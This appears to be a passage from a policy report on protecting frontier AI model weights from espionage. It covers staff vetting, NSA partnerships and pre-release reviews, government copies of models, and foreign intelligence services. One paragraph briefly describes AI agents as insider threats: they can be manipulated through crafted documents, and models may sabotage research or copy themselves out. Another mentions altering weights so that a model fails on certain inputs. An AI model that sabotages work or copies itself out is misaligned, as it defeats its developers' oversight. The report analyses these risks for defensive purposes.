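The United States has recently tried looking for spies mainly among people with ties to one country. In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. It had some clear successes. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

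Many other cases involved no theft. Prosecutors charged academics with hiding Chinese jobs or grants from universities and funding agencies, and several of these cases collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022, a year after his arrest. By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted 148 defendants, nearly 90% of whom were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter had been convicted, although many cases were still open.

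The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security work, said he had found no racial bias in the decisions to prosecute, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

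AI companies could repeat this mistake, since their vetting would also rely on forms about foreign ties. People leave things out because they are careless, find a question unclear, or fear losing the job if they answer honestly. Investigators who treat every omission as a sign of espionage will mostly flag employees who were frightened or disorganised. Anna Puglisi, the former counterintelligence officer, told the Senate that China deliberately exploits its diaspora and that the United States must counter this while protecting the rights of people of Chinese ethnicity.

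### What vetting can detect

Vetting is good at finding facts that leave records, such as a false identity, an invented degree, large debts or an undeclared company. Detecting false identities is useful to AI companies. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in a filing to the US securities regulator that people seeking jobs under false identities had targeted it, and that it expects this to continue.

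A check before hiring cannot show what an employee will decide later. Linwei Ding, for example, had worked at Google for three years before he began copying its documents. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* lists pre-employment screening as one of three kinds of personnel security measure. Requiring staff to declare outside jobs and checking foreign business registers would have been more likely than pre-employment screening to expose Ding's second job.

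Skilled spies can also pass repeated checks. Britain cleared Klaus Fuchs for atomic research even though he had been a communist in Germany. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years and passed two lie-detector tests in that time.

Spies are rare, so even an accurate check mostly flags innocent people. Suppose 2,000 employees have sensitive access and two of them work for a foreign service. If a check catches 80% of spies and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, the expected result is

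2 × 0.8 = 1.6 spies

1,998 × 0.05 ≈ 100 innocent people

More than 60 innocent employees come under suspicion for every spy. The company can reasonably look more closely at all of them, but dismissing them all would remove a twentieth of its most trusted staff and might still leave a spy in place.

Coercion through family abroad is even harder to detect. An investigator can find out that Jun's parents live in China, but not whether an official will one day pressure them. Dabbar told the Senate that Chinese law requires citizens to hand over information when the state directs them to. Jun may be loyal to his employer, with clean finances and truthful forms, until someone threatens his father. If 500 of the 2,000 employees have close relatives in China and both spies are among them, a rule that flags employees with such relatives would catch both spies along with 498 innocent people, but it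 would miss an employee without such relatives who sold the weights to pay off a debt.

Whether Jun reports the threat depends largely on how he expects the company to respond. If it removes people from their jobs as soon as they mention pressure on their relatives, he has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the foreign service can then use his silence as further leverage. A company that promised to protect his job and bring in the FBI would be more likely to hear about the threat. It might have to move him away from sensitive work for a while, and could do little for his father.

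AI systems with access to the weights fall outside all these checks, although they can do an insider's work. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) criticise the near-total lack of contact between AI development and traditional personnel security, even though organisations are giving AI tools tasks that people used to do. An AI agent has no debts and no relatives to threaten, but an outsider may be able to manipulate it with a cleverly written document. Thiergart and colleagues treat models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as insider threats, and leave specific defences to a later version of the standard.

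## Intelligence agencies as protectors, customers and collectors

AI companies cannot search intelligence files when they vet their staff, so they depend on the agencies that hold them. In June 2026 President Trump told those agencies to help willing companies protect their models. In the same week he told them to examine new models before release, use the most advanced ones in their own work and collect more information on foreign AI. Much of this work went to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's secret networks.

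### Help for willing companies

In September 2023 the NSA's director, Paul Nakasone, announced an AI Security Center, which he said would help industry understand and prevent threats to its intellectual property (The Washington Times, 2023). SecurityWeek reported that he placed it inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the NSA works with private companies to protect the US defence industry. A year later the head of the Collaboration Center told The Washington Times (2024) that she was forming a small number of partnerships with key AI companies. In April 2024 the AI Security Center and allied agencies published guidance that recommends isolated storage for weights, but they wrote it mainly for organisations that run models built by others.

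Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies through the AI Security Center (section 4(c)). The partnerships are meant to secure America's "most cutting-edge AI technologies", including against distillation. The table lists the help they may include, with examples of its use against theft.

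| Help | Possible use against theft |
|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Warning a company which groups are after it and how they work |
| Joint red-team exercises | Showing how a skilled attacker would get at a model |
| Assistance with vetting | Checking applicants against intelligence files |
| Joint security research | Developing protections that no company could develop alone |
| Physical and cyber security for data centres | Making break-ins harder |
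| Technical support like that for defence contractors | Finding exposed machines and blocking known malicious sites |

Under the memorandum, the partnerships "may" include these things, so the agencies could comply by offering one or two of them. A company can refuse them all. The memorandum also sets no minimum security level for partners.

The 120 days ended on 3 October. By then the NSA had helped to publish the September advisory on distillation, but no agency had published a list of partner companies or described any improvement in how those companies store weights. Some of the work may be secret, since the memorandum also called for a classified annex. Security reviews reported in December put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, but this doesn't show that the partnerships failed, because new buildings and hardware take far longer than four months.

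In its fullest public account, on 8 December, the NSA said it was working with AI laboratories to defend against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). This is more specific than the White House's 2024 judgement that foreign states want American AI, because the NSA named models as a target. But in the published statement the NSA did not identify a foreign service, describe an attempt or claim that anyone had copied weights, and "targeting their models" could also mean distilling them. The agency also had a reason to emphasise protection. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, notes that the statement appeared to respond to reports that the NSA was restricting companies' research.

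Companies that accept the government's help also have to deal with it as a customer. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, write that the government depends on models it cannot build. It therefore offers developers contracts and security partnerships, and threatens to end the contracts of those that limit how it uses their models. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year, for example to keep sharing threat intelligence. An agency could then keep warning a developer about spies after it had stopped buying the developer's models.

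### Examining models before release

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells several agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also choose those partners together with the government.

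The order rules out a mandatory licence for new models. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes the critic Christopher Koopman, who points out that a developer who declines to join the programme can still be given the label. The NSA decides whether the label applies using a secret test that the developer cannot contest. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days of access. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to that draft, said the order's shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

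The order requires government access to come with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insiders. It leaves the details to a framework that the White House finished by its August deadline but declined to publish, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing people briefed on the contents, reports that models under review would stay in high-security environments, few employees could access them, and detailed logs would record who did. The framework covers only closed models and does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" abilities that bring a model within it.

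These protections address the right risks, but outsiders cannot tell how strong they are. "High-security" could mean anything from an ordinary government cloud to an isolated network with SL5 protection. The export rule of January 2025 had at least set public tests for data centres abroad, such as the limit on how fast anyone could extract the weights. It makes some sense to keep the location of the machines secret, since an attacker could use it, but there is less reason to hide the minimum standard, which a developer needs to know before it decides whether to hand over a model. Fortune (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules".

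A theft during a review does less damage if the model is close to release, and the framework's organisers encouraged companies to submit models at that stage. If the public gets the model a month later, the thief has it about a month sooner than by stealing it after release. The thief gains more if the developer withholds the model from the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

The government also has a civilian testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from the Office of Senator Budd refers to reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are right, outsiders lost some of the few public results they could have compared with the NSA's secret assessments.

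*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps to set the threshold and decides which models cross it. It proposes that independent, government-funded research centres assess the models, while officials keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on money from AI developers. They would catch some mistakes, but involving them would give more people and machines access to unreleased models.

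### The NSA as a customer

The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) explains that this access could mean sending questions to a model on the developer's servers, running a copy on a government network, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. A government copy would be another set of weights that a thief could steal. Sending questions to the developer's servers creates no new copy, but the questions could reveal what the agency is working on.

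The NSA was using versions of Mythos experimentally, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Defense One. Officials told the newspaper that the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to help it use the model. It was unconfirmed whether that use included attacks.

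The wider military is also buying models. Eight AI companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on the Defense Department's classified networks, according to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). NSPM-11 directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers. It also directs them to ensure that no company can disable or change a system they depend on without the government's approval. One way to do that is to run a copy that the developer cannot access.

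The export ban on Anthropic's models gave the NSA a practical reason to want such copies. In June, another department's order cut off parts of the agency from Mythos 5. US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, has prepared for supply problems differently. According to *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (Axios, 2026), one of the command's generals said it was building systems that could switch between models of any origin, including open models made in China.

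### Collecting on foreign AI

Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 requires the director of national intelligence to prioritise the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI that threatens US security or competitiveness. This requirement covers foreign governments' AI policies and the whole "AI technology stack", which the memorandum defines to include chips, data, models and applications. The State Department is to work out how to share suitable findings with allies.

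The memorandum's use of "collection" is broad enough to include stealing weights, though it does not order anyone to do so and there is no public evidence that a US agency has. The NSA has previously broken into Huawei's servers and obtained source code for some of the Chinese company's products, as documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 showed.

Executive Order 14086, which President Biden signed in 2022, allowed American intelligence agencies to collect foreign trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies a commercial advantage. Under that rule, the NSA could copy an unreleased Chinese model to find out whether the model could attack American power stations, but not to help OpenAI build a better product. Chinese officials cannot check how an agency uses what it takes, so they have to guard against both uses.

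The best Chinese models are usually free to download, so US analysts can test them without spying. Spying is more useful for learning what a download does not reveal, such as how many chips a laboratory has, what it has not released, and whether the army has trained a special version. It could also show that a Chinese organisation was running stolen American weights.

### More places to attack

Every government copy of a model is another place from which someone could steal it. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of copying a model from its developer in a given year, and a 3% chance at each of four government sites. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

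1 − 0.9 × 0.97⁴ ≈ 20%

The risk has doubled, although each government site is much safer than the company. These numbers are invented, and four well-guarded sites would add little to the risk of a developer that already keeps copies in dozens of commercial data centres. The increase is most serious for unreleased models, which few people outside the company could otherwise reach.

NSPM-11 is likely to increase the number of copies of model weights. Section 4(f) gives agencies 120 days to set up exchanges for sharing AI models across several protected networks. Another section sets the same deadline for a common strategy with basic security practices, so the agencies were supposed to set up the exchanges and write the basic rules at the same time.

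Government networks are also vulnerable to theft. In November 2026 Nextgov reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA lost control of some of its most valuable hacking tools, which, like model weights, were files that anyone with a copy could use. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tools in 2016 and 2017, and North Korean hackers then used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

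The Congressional Research Service warns that attackers could also target the information about models and cyber threats that the government collects in its systems under the executive order. A reviewer may ask a developer about its model's architecture, training data and security tests. A spy who obtained the answers would have some of the information needed to run stolen weights, and might also learn some of the training methods.

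The agencies can reduce these risks by testing models on the developer's machines. But then the developer can see the tests, some of which are classified because they show what the NSA knows about hacking. The NSA therefore has a legitimate reason to run its own copy, even though that creates another copy for spies to target.

### Who gets a model first

An agency that hacks foreign networks benefits from having a powerful model before anyone else. The NSA could use a software flaw to enter a foreign network for as long as nobody else finds it, but defenders with such a model may find and fix it. The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to report and which to keep secret, and the NSA takes part. The executive order works against keeping flaws secret by creating a clearinghouse to find them and distribute fixes.

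Officials disagreed about early access before the order. In May, some wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In April, the NSA, which conducts cyberattacks as well as defending against them, already had Mythos Preview, while CISA, the main civilian agency that helps defend critical infrastructure, did not. Anthropic controlled access to the model, so this does not prove that the NSA kept it from CISA.

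The NSA's influence may go further than the order allows. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. It also reports that officials asked AI companies to pause research on breaking encryption, partly because they feared China would steal the results. The NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology", but *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

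According to the Reuters story in The Straits Times, the NSA was also considering a requirement that it be the first to see any important AI-assisted discovery in code-breaking, along with mandatory government security clearances for people doing such sensitive work. Early notice could help the agency protect companies by warning them and replacing weak encryption before an enemy exploited it, but it could also let the agency collect intelligence by reading foreign messages until everyone had switched. The public would struggle to tell which purpose explained a delay in disclosure.

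Collection can also improve protection. The NSA may learn from a Chinese network that hackers are preparing to attack an American developer, and warn the company. But if the warning would reveal how the NSA got into that network, the agency may delay it or leave out details the company needs. Jay Clayton, who oversees such choices as director of national intelligence, also leads the White House task force on AI, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). He is therefore responsible for both foreign collection and advice on AI's risks and opportunities.

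### Chinese counterintelligence

Chen Yixin heads China's Ministry of State Security, which spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home. In September 2026, the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published his article on six risks of AI. Martin (2026) translates parts of it in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Chen put threats to China's political system first and also included espionage and data leaks. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

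Chen also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an "international public good". The argument suits China, whose developers publish many of their weights while American companies keep theirs closed. China still guards its own secrets, and in 2023 it revised its Counter-Espionage Law to protect all documents, data and materials related to national security and interests, which could include unpublished weights or training methods.

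Chinese authorities have tried to limit what AI researchers might reveal abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that they had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, fearing that travellers would disclose confidential information or that the US government would detain them as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand. Soon afterwards The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because their parent company held their passports. Such limits protect training methods more than weights, and make it harder for foreign intelligence agencies to recruit the people who know those methods.

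Weights are worth stealing only until they are published. Someone who copied Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights at its launch would have had them a few weeks before their public release. Unreleased models, training methods and versions adapted for the Chinese army remain worth stealing for longer.

Open release also makes sabotage more attractive. A foreign service that broke into a developer's servers before publication could try to alter the weights so that the model failed on certain inputs, and thousands of users would then download the altered model. The developer would therefore have to protect the weights from tampering even though it planned to give them away.

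The United States faces the same problem as it tries to promote its own open models. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in August that he wanted American open models to become the world's preferred choice. On the same day, the White House told developers that its testing programme would exclude open models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

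### Other countries' services

Much less is known about other countries. On 22 June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint statement on AI. The NSA published it as a call to act quickly because AI was transforming cyber risk. It mainly covered what attackers can do with AI, whereas the alliance's 2024 guidance had also covered the storage of weights. Britain's National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises technology companies on protecting their research and staff.

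Russia's foreign intelligence service has broken into Microsoft, but no public evidence shows that it was after models. North Korea has long placed workers with false identities in Western technology companies, usually to earn money. Nextgov reported in December 2026 that Amazon had flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives to get jobs there. An operative who was hired could also look for weights, though stealing several terabytes of data is harder than collecting a salary.

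### The White House Accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Deutscher (2026) describes four sets of practices in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*. Companies should test their models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from launching cyberattacks, put a dedicated team in charge of these controls, hire an outside auditor to check them, and give oversight to an independent board committee. None of the practices she describes deals with the theft of weights. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". A company could choose to have its auditor examine how it stores weights.

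Three major frontier AI bills were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Fortune (2026) reported that she wants a civilian body to oversee AI, so the bill would shift some influence away from the NSA. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

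These provisions cover testing, release and liability, and none requires a company to protect its weights from spies. A regulator that can block a release could perhaps demand better security first, but that would not protect a model the company uses only internally. Evaluators inside the companies might notice poor security, but they would also need vetting, because a foreign service could try to recruit them.

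An earlier bill, a July draft from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), includes "model theft or extraction attacks" among the ways someone could exploit a weakness in an AI system. The passage is a definition, so it does not itself require developers to prevent such attacks. The bill would also provide for testing frontier models before public release, which would again give people outside the company access to them.
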